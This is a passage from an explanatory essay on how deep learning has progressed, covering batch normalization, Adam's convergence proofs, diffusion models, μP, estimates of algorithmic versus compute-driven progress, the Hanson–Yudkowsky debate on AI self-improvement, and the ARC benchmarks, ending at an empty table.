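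Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation the following year in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). After the normalization, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The network still trained about as well as one with normal batch normalization. They found no link between the gain in performance and more stable inputs.

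*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) argues that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, and proves that this happens under certain conditions. The slope at one point then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take longer steps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes another cause. Doubling all of a unit's weights doubles both its totals and their spread, so the normalized values stay the same. Only the direction of the weight vector affects these values, and training can adjust its length separately.

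Batch normalization worked before anyone could explain why, and theorists have since supplied several partial explanations. But Ioffe and Szegedy found it by following a hypothesis, probably a wrong one, about what slowed training down, rather than by trying things at random.

### Adam

Researchers also kept using Adam, the most popular method for adjusting a network's parameters, after others found a mistake in its theory. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the current slope of the error. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent slopes, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it changes the parameter by

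−α × m / √v

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Dividing by √v means that parameters with small slopes move about as far as parameters with large ones. Two further settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly m and v forget old slopes, and values close to 1 give a long memory.

Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam converges, meaning that its long-run average error is no worse than that of the best fixed choice of parameters. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) showed that the proof was wrong because it assumed that the learning rate divided by √v never grows, when in fact it can grow if v shrinks.

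They also gave a simple example in which Adam fails. Suppose a parameter x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the slope of the error is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to 1, so the total error is lowest at x = −1. In each round of three steps, gradient descent moves x down by 3 units and up by 2, where a unit is the learning rate, so x eventually reaches −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the large slope by a large √v. It moves x down by 1.05 units and then up by 0.76 and 0.97, a net rise of 0.68 units per round, so x ends up at 1, where the total error is highest.

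Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version of Adam, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) found a flaw in the proof for AMSGrad and repaired it for some settings. Most practitioners kept using Adam. The ICLR conference gave Reddi and colleagues a best-paper award in 2018, and gave Adam its award for lasting influence in 2025 (ICLR, 2025).

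Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why Adam works in practice despite the counterexample from Reddi and colleagues, who chose β₁ and β₂ first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. Practitioners instead adjust the settings to suit a given problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed problem Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is less than √β₂. In general, Adam gets only near a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the best solution. The minimum β₂ depends on the batch size, so they advise raising β₂ when batches are small.

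Their result does not contradict the counterexample, which other researchers have strengthened. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows that for any fixed β₁ and β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails, even if no slope exceeds 3. The same is true of several related methods, including the newer Muon.

Theorists have explained when Adam can fail and given some advice on tuning it, but only years after it became standard. An engineer who insisted on a valid proof in 2018 would have given up a method that was later used to train GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek's models.

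### Diffusion models

Theory came first for diffusion models, which generate images and other data. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. The paper drew on non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water.

Their program gradually destroys a picture by adding random noise. If each step adds 2 per cent noise, a pixel changes by the rule

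new value = √0.98 × old value + √0.02 × noise

After t steps, the original picture accounts for 0.98ᵗ of the variation between pixels. That share is 98 per cent after one step and less than 2 per cent after 200, when the picture looks like pure noise.

Mathematicians had shown that when the steps of such a process are small enough, each backward step has the same simple form as a forward one, a small shift plus a little randomness. So although countless pictures could have produced the same noise, a network can work backwards by learning only how to shift a picture towards a slightly cleaner one. Repeating this many times, starting from pure noise, produces a new picture.

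The method came from an idea in physics, and its derivation gave Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues good reason to expect it to work before they built it. But for several years, other methods produced much sharper images. Researchers improved the method by trial, partly by departing from the theory. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained the network to predict the noise in each picture, and they dropped a weighting that the derivation called for because the images looked better without it. Companies soon built popular image generators on this version.

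### Tuning a small model for a large one

A developer has to choose a learning rate before training a network. Trying many values on a very large model costs too much, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived rules, called **maximal-update parametrization** or μP, for adjusting the settings to a network's width, the number of units in a layer, so that a learning rate tuned on a small model can be used for a large one.

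Each unit in a neural network adds up n products of inputs and weights. The weights start out random, so many of the products cancel, and the typical total grows only in proportion to √n. Engineers had long divided the starting weights by √n to keep the totals steady. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their effect grows in proportion to n.

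Suppose every input is 1, and one training step moves each weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. The total rises by 0.1 with 100 inputs and by 10 with 10,000 inputs, and a change as large as 10 would probably ruin the network. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so the wider layer needs a learning rate 100 times smaller to keep the change at 0.1.

Yang and Hu worked out the full set of rules by asking what happens as the width grows without limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that every workable choice leads to one of two outcomes. In one, called "lazy", the units inside the network hardly change during training, and the network can only recombine the random features it started with. In the other, the units learn new features from the data. μP gives the second outcome, and because its rules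 rescale the learning rate for each layer, the best base learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider.

In 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once, whereas trying ten settings at full size would have taken ten full training runs.

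μP's rules do not give the best learning rate, so somebody still has to find it by trial on the small model. The derivation also assumes extremely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues concede that it does not fully explain why the method works so well on networks of ordinary size. Still, μP does for neural networks roughly what the ratio V/nD did for Durand's propellers, because it lets researchers learn about large models from trials on small ones.

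### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, most of them at universities, want far more than a few such rules. They expect a theory they call **learning mechanics**, which would start from the rules of training and predict how well a network performs, what its internal features look like and how these change as it learns. They want laws for averages over many parameters and examples, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. These laws should accurately predict what usually happens, with clear limits on where each prediction applies, whereas older learning theory mostly proved guarantees for the worst case.

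They admit that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that training large models is still "more alchemy than science". But they point out that researchers know the exact rule that changes a neural network's parameters and can record every value, which is more than biologists can do with a brain. Neural networks are hard to understand because so many parts interact.

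One kind of evidence they offer is that theorists can solve simplified networks exactly. Take a network that multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, a and b, and has to learn to multiply it by s. If a and b start out small and equal, their product u changes at the rate

2u(s − u)

Starting from u = 0.001, the network takes 1.04 units of time to get halfway to s = 4 and 3.45 units to get halfway to s = 1. If it learns both patterns at the same time, it learns half of the strong one before it learns 1 per cent of the weak one. Under suitable assumptions, larger networks of this kind learn in the same stages. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

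Simple measured laws are a second kind of evidence. Scaling laws are the best known, and another concerns sharpness, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes. Suppose the error is ½sw², where w is a parameter and s is the sharpness. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηs). If η is 0.1, a sharpness of 15 gives a factor of −0.5 and w settles towards zero, while a sharpness of 25 gives a factor of −1.5 and w swings more widely with each step. Training becomes unstable when s exceeds 2/η, which here is 20.

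In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, one of the twelve, and other researchers found that when they trained ordinary networks using all the data at each step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Textbook theory predicted that training would diverge. Within a few years, theorists worked out that the swings in the parameters push them towards flatter regions, and they can now predict the path of the parameters closely. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises in the first place.

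Simon and colleagues also cite similarities between networks built quite differently. Two diffusion models with different designs can turn the same noise into almost identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity. If many designs lead to the same result, a theory may be able to leave out most of their details.

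This evidence makes some theory of training very likely, since parts of it already exist. It supports a single theory that covers everything on the list less strongly, because the networks theorists can solve leave out most of what makes a language model powerful, and each success covers only one part of training.

The open problems that Simon and colleagues list are also central. Nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in scaling laws before training any models, or explain why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent. Theorists have no general mathematical description of natural data such as text and images, and no agreed definition of a "feature". Simon and colleagues expect these problems to be solved within the next decade.

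To the objection that decades of effort have produced no such theory, they reply that most of the phenomena worth explaining are recent, and that other sciences also took decades. Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, but they think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since they wrote, so the theory may arrive sooner than they expected, and with less human help.

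### Testing in place of understanding

Nguyen helps explain why the field has done so well without such a theory. He distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear definitions), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (making systems that perform reliably). When engineers test an aircraft, they already have a theory that narrows down how it will behave. In deep learning, he argues, testing "substitutes for" prior understanding.

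Trial and error works in AI because developers can train a system directly on a measure of success, or keep whichever changes raise its score on a test. Doctors can't test thousands of variations of a drug on patients this way. Nguyen notes that AI researchers create the things they study, so each new generation of models gives theorists something else to explain.

Researchers could inspect the rules in earlier symbolic AI programs, but these programs failed outside narrow settings. Classical statistical methods came with mathematical guarantees but improved less as models got larger. Deep learning overtook both after researchers accepted that they would understand less about how it worked.

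Testing has its own weaknesses. Some image classifiers recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to rely on the background. A test that only showed cows in fields would have missed this. Nguyen also thinks that continual learning, which current models are bad at, may remain a problem partly because nobody has a good test for it. He concludes that general AI may need no theory of intelligence if researchers can agree on how to measure it. Such agreement is hard to reach while people still disagree about what general AI is.

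### Training and intelligence

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche thinks people have misinterpreted the success of deep learning. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2018), he describes neural networks as a way of fitting functions, which are rules that turn an input into an output. He argues that researchers had discovered that some tasks once thought to require reasoning, such as recognising objects and translating text, were simple enough for a function fitted to data. Many animals, for example, see very well but can't reason as people do. Darwiche considers the discovery important, but more as a finding about the tasks than about intelligence.

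Darwiche contrasts fitted functions with explicit models of how the world works. Suppose a network learns from weather records that a falling barometer comes before a storm. It can predict storms well, but the records don't show whether holding the needle still would prevent one. Someone who knows that air pressure moves the needle can tell that it wouldn't. Judea Pearl, Darwiche's colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, had shown mathematically that observations can't settle such questions without some assumptions about causes.

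Language models have since gone well past the limit Darwiche seemed to have in mind. They can answer the barometer question, because people have written a great deal about causes, and they can write proofs and long programs. "Fitting a function" describes how training sets the parameters. It does not rule out that the fitted network contains something like a model of the world, or that it reasons when it writes out many steps. But Darwiche was right that researchers had no theory of which abilities fitting functions to data could produce, and they still have none.

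Learning mechanics would not automatically supply the new theory that general AI may need. Simon and colleagues, who propose it, compare it to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers take trained networks apart to find out how they work, to biology. They compare the study of what a model can do and what goals it has to psychology, and they place learning mechanics furthest from that study.

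If learning mechanics succeeded completely, a developer could calculate the best learning rate, the order in which a network would learn different patterns, and its final error in predicting text. But as with scaling laws, she could not work out from that error alone what the system would be able to do. A theory of natural data might help, because a network's abilities must come largely from patterns in its training data, but developing one is still an open problem.

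Hutter's AIXI has the opposite gap. It is a precise theory of ideal intelligence, but nobody can use it to choose a learning rate.

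## Where the measured progress came from

Researchers have made many changes to neural networks since 2012, including Adam, batch normalization and the transformer. Several teams have tried to measure whether a few such changes produced most of the progress or many small ones did.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as that level. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, so the amount needed had halved about every fifteen months.

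**Effective compute** is actual compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. An image classifier trained in 2019 with ten times AlexNet's compute had 440 times its effective compute, because algorithmic progress since AlexNet added a factor of 44.

The best-known estimate for text comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the prediction errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training text counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, though anything from five to fourteen months would fit the data. From 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of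 the two, grew about 22 billionfold.

Since the gains multiply, people usually divide the credit by counting factors of ten. The millionfold gain from compute is six factors of ten and the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is about 4.3, so compute gets 58 per cent of the credit. Using another method, Ho and colleagues gave compute between 60 and 95 per cent. They estimated that the transformer alone had cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is a fifth of the algorithmic total when counted in factors of ten. They also warned that they had not seen a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data.

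### A common scale for different tests

Prediction error is a poor guide to particular abilities, and tests of those abilities wear out quickly, because within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right. Old and new models have therefore often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the formula

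score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model two units below it scores 12 per cent.

Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy test and a newer one scores 88 per cent. On a hard test, the newer model scores 12 per cent and the newest scores 50 per cent. The newest model is then four units above the old one, although the two have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the most widely used summary of progress, applies this method to current results and rescales the numbers.

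To get from this scale to algorithmic progress, the team had to know how much capability a developer gains from compute alone. Each generation of Meta's Llama models includes small and large versions trained in the same way. Within a generation, capability rose on average by 0.168 units whenever compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The leading models meanwhile gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

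e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

A developer could therefore match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. But this estimate is based on three generations of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold gain and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. The full uncertainty range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

According to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about 25-fold a year (6 × 4.1). Over three years, compute would grow 69-fold and efficiency 216-fold, so effective compute would grow about 15,000-fold. On a log scale, better methods would account for 56 per cent of that growth. Their share would be zero at the bottom of the range for efficiency growth and 73 per cent at the top, so we can't tell from the sixfold figure whether methods or compute mattered more.

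### Taking a modern network apart

Both estimates define algorithmic progress as the progress that compute does not explain, so they provide little evidence about which changes produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual changes. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

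| Modern part | Alternative | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Normalization before each operation** | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| **AdamW, a version of Adam** | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| **Rotary method of marking word order** | The 2017 method | 1.44× |
| **SwiGLU units** | Older GeLU units | 1.17× |
| **Newer schedule for the learning rate** | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

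The savings from the changes made since 2017 overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the changes at once, the saving was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did because its other parts are designed for a different engine, so a tester would give the modern engine too much credit.

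They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017, which reads a text one word at a time. At this small scale, a transformer with all the later refinements needed 7.9 times less compute. Including published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better training text, raises the total reduction to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate was 22,000-fold, almost 300 times as large.

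### An advantage that grows with scale

The team found a likely explanation for the gap when they trained networks of many sizes. They fitted a curve to each design, with C for compute and a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below:

transformer: error above the floor = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much compute reduces the transformer's error above the floor by 19 per cent and the LSTM's by 14 per cent. The LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match its performance, and that multiple roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was about 8 at an easy level of performance and 29 at a harder one, and it comes to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. A transformer without the later refinements improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one, so those refinements save about the same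 proportion of compute at every size.

Replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text with Hoffmann's also matters more at large scales, since the two rules give similar results for small models. Extending both rules to about 10²² operations, a typical budget for 2023, gives the following results.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| **From the LSTM to the transformer** | 352× | 72 per cent |
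| **From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's** | 3.7× | 16 per cent |
| **Everything else in the calculation** | 2.6× | 12 per cent |
| **Total** | About 3,360× | 100 per cent |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it relies on a long extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, less than 1/60,000 of the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by 25 per cent, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, and one way of doing the calculation gives a much wider range. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The total varied across these checks, but the same two changes always accounted for most of it.

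The experiments also left out improvements in training text. Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that most progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, now comes from data. Better data could come from thousands of small decisions about what to include, which would raise the Edisonian share of progress.

### When an idea needs compute to pay off

The progress required both inventing the transformer and paying for the computers that raised its advantage from a factor of 8 to a factor of 352. There is no unique way to divide the credit between the two.

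The share of progress credited to new methods can depend on whether we count them before or after the extra compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another in 2026 with new methods and three times as much compute. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so effective compute grew tenfold. If we count the extra compute first, it accounts for a factor of 3 and the new methods for 3.3. But the new methods are worth a factor of only 2.5 at the 2025 scale, so if we count them first, the extra compute accounts for a factor of 4.

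Measured progress also depends on the model chosen as the starting point. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers of one fixed design, which needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at every size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their measured efficiency would grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but would not grow at all compared with the ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like a series of inventions may therefore be the effect of using one invention with more and more compute.

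*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same objection to economic models that multiply compute by a single number for the quality of the methods. In the extreme alternative it considers, better methods stop helping once there isn't enough compute to use them.

Engineering work can fail to show up in measurements of algorithmic progress at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and developers connect more of them. If engineers solve this problem every year, the share of each chip's capacity in use stays about the same. An outsider would see more compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the work may have taken a lot of ingenuity.

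Scale also affects how people find ideas. An idea whose advantage grows with compute can look useless, or even harmful, in a small-scale test, as the transformer did in Karpathy's digit experiment. Researchers who screen ideas on small models may therefore discard the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. They also think future progress may depend more on new designs than on refinements. That is closer to the Einsteinian answer on size, but it leaves open whether a theory will supply those designs.

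### Progress after pretraining

The estimates so far mostly concern pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

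A rough check supports him. Public estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a leading model in November 2026 would have used more than 10²⁷. A model that used 10²⁶ would mean growth of only about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-4. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, better methods would then account for about 80 per cent of the progress. This compares models from two companies, and the largest Claude models may have used more. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not leave out a large second stage of training.

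Kaplan's other figures show where some of the gain came from. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's Chinese report on the article, lists models' prediction errors after pretraining beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Prediction error after pretraining | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
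| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

These errors are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because prediction error depends on the test text and how a program splits it into tokens. The reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same prediction error. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same error, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

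This is compatible with the 2024 estimate that compute mattered more, because that estimate covered prediction error up to 2023, whereas Kaplan is writing about abilities in the years since. "Algorithmic progress" here includes any improvement other than more compute, from a new training method to a better set of practice problems, so this does not show that new ideas have overtaken engineering. Pretraining still matters too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower prediction error and a much higher score than the company's best public model.

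### Bends and jumps in the index

The index mostly shows changes in the rate of progress, rather than the jump in level it should show if one large idea had transformed AI overnight. *A Rosetta Stone* reports one such change in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. The paper treats this result cautiously. In simulated data with no acceleration, its method still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average.

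Later data support a bend around that time. Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. The most likely cause of the 2024 bend is the arrival of reasoning models, which by one estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the bend came mainly from one company's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, overtook the others and so became the leading edge of the index. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. On this account, each company had one speedup, perhaps from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning.

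METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has a different explanation. As Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports, METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and thought that AI systems doing research had probably caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts their share below half, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

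labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In the model, doubling research labour gives 1.46 times as much progress, while doubling both inputs gives twice as much. The model assumes an Edisonian process in which researchers think of ideas and test them to find out which work.

The best candidate for a real jump is Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimates its score from Anthropic's chart at about 161, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the old rate, those eight points would have taken six months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers several possible explanations, including that Anthropic had been behind and caught up, or that it had trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. If the jump came from using much more compute, it would not be evidence of a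 major new idea.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, long before anyone had such data, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the size of AI advances on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a few deep insights into intelligence could make an enormous range of problems solvable at once. He pointed out that human brains differ little in design from those of chimpanzees, and that evolution produced the difference in a short time, yet only humans built a civilisation. He expected an AI that could improve its own design to get far ahead of everyone else in weeks or hours rather than years.

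Hanson replied that innovation rarely works that way. Most economic growth comes from many improvements, nearly all of them small, and firms copy and trade them, so no single project gets far ahead of the world. He also thought that AI systems needed knowledge more than a better design. In his post "I Heart CYC", he praised Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, whose staff were writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, and agreed with Lenat that architecture is overrated.

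Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their argument in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and within three days surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted. Hanson answered that one success at a board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. In a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts, he added that citations are spread across papers in AI much as they are in other fields, which suggests that AI's breakthroughs are not unusually large. But citations measure attention, and a widely cited paper may have done little to reduce the compute that AI systems need.

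Hanson's best evidence is that progress has been smooth. In 2013 Katja Grace studied several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. Hernandez and Brown quote her finding that improvements tend to be incremental and form a fairly smooth curve. Leading companies have also stayed close together. *A Rosetta Stone* places the ten best models of late 2025 within 0.2 units of each other. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth equalled about four months of progress.

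Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on architecture. Cyc's hand-written knowledge contributed almost nothing to today's leading systems, which learn from raw text with a design that takes only a few pages to describe. If the removal experiments are right, the switch to that design accounts for nearly three-quarters of the measured efficiency gain by 2023. Hanson can fairly reply that the models still needed immense human knowledge, and that this knowledge is no less important because they copied it from text instead of having people type it in.

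The transformer is best seen as a large insight with slow effects, a combination that neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described. Its advantage grew over six years as companies bought more computers, and because its inventors had published it, their competitors gained as much as they did. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to right about how large one idea can be, and Hanson about how fast and how widely the benefits arrive. Yudkowsky's central prediction was about AI that improves itself, and the disputed acceleration at Anthropic is the first real evidence on that. A doubling of pace over a year is well short of what he described, but the acceleration may have only begun.

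### What a smooth total can hide

A smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, so it is weaker evidence for small steps than it looks. The industry's curve was fairly straight in 2025, even though OpenAI and Anthropic each went through an abrupt change at a different time. Combining many tests can also hide jumps. On a plain average of 38 tests, a model that went from zero to a perfect score on one of them would gain only 2.6 points. The Epoch index also reduces all the results to a single number, though not by plain averaging. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number was needed to capture the combination, common in Claude models, of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics.

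*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified margins of error, but these margins don't account for abilities that nobody tests. *A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that its tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism, and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Most such tests also start afresh with each question, so the index might hardly change if someone found a way for models to keep learning on the job, which critics call the most important missing ability.

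## What evidence would tell the two views apart

An observation supports the Edisonian or the Einsteinian view only if that view made it more probable beforehand than the other view did. People often count a model's success or failure on a hard test as evidence for their own side without asking what the other side had expected.

### How much one result should count

In arithmetic, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on one view / its probability on the other)

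Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely. An Edisonian gives an 80 per cent chance that a model built with known methods will pass a certain test by the end of next year, and an Einsteinian gives 40 per cent. If a model passes, the odds become 2 to 1 for the Edisonian view, a probability of 67 per cent. If none does, the probability of the Edisonian view falls to 25 per cent, because the Edisonian gave that result a 20 per cent chance and the Einsteinian gave it 60 per cent. If both had said 80 per cent, neither result would have changed the odds.

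Three such tests provide less evidence when their results are related. If the results were unrelated, three passes would give odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If all three tests needed the same ability, so that any model that passed one would pass the others, both sides would expect the other two passes after the first, and the odds would stay at 2 to 1. Real AI tests are closer to this second case, because scores on most of them rise together.

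### Definitions fixed in advance

Both sides can claim the same advance, as they can with the transformer. If a company releases a model in 2028 that keeps learning on the job, an Edisonian can call it engineering because the model is still a neural network, and an Einsteinian can call it a new idea because nobody knew how to do it in 2026.

They could prevent this by agreeing on definitions now, such as these:

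- **Known methods** are those that somebody had published, or used in a released model, by 1 December 2026.
- **A new idea** is a change to a system's design or training that nobody had published by then, and without which the largest models of the day would need at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same scores on tests chosen in advance.
- **An idea comes from theory** if its inventors derived it from principles and predicted its advantage before their first successful trial. Otherwise it comes from experiment.
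- **General AI** means one definition that both sides accept, along with the tests that will show whether a system meets it.

The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but researchers can check whether a change meets it. The definition has to name a scale because the transformer, measured against a 2016 baseline, meets the threshold at the scale of 2023 but not in small models. The transformer would count as a new idea that came from experiment.

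It also helps to name the missing abilities before anyone supplies them. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, identifies two from Hassabis's interviews: continual learning and world models. If developers provide both through many small changes, none of which meets the threshold, the Edisonian will have made a correct prediction that could have proved false.

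### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the best-known tests that were supposed to need new ideas. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

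Chollet did not expect language models to solve these puzzles just by getting bigger. When he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize competition in June 2024, they said that progress towards general AI had stalled and needed new ideas. At the time, GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. Chollet was right about size. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation behind the prize, reports that models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026.

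Models that reason at length did far better. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024, using a great deal of compute. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, but predicted that o3 might score below 30 per cent on his next test. It scored 3 per cent on that test, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few keys to press, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from two months earlier, predicted that the new test "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory. The score for each level is

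(human actions / AI actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent. In a game with five levels, the first counts for only a fifteenth of the total. A system that finished nothing but the first level of every game, in twice the human number of actions, would score 1/15 × 1/4, or 1.7 per cent. The best model at the launch scored 0.5 per cent.

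| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
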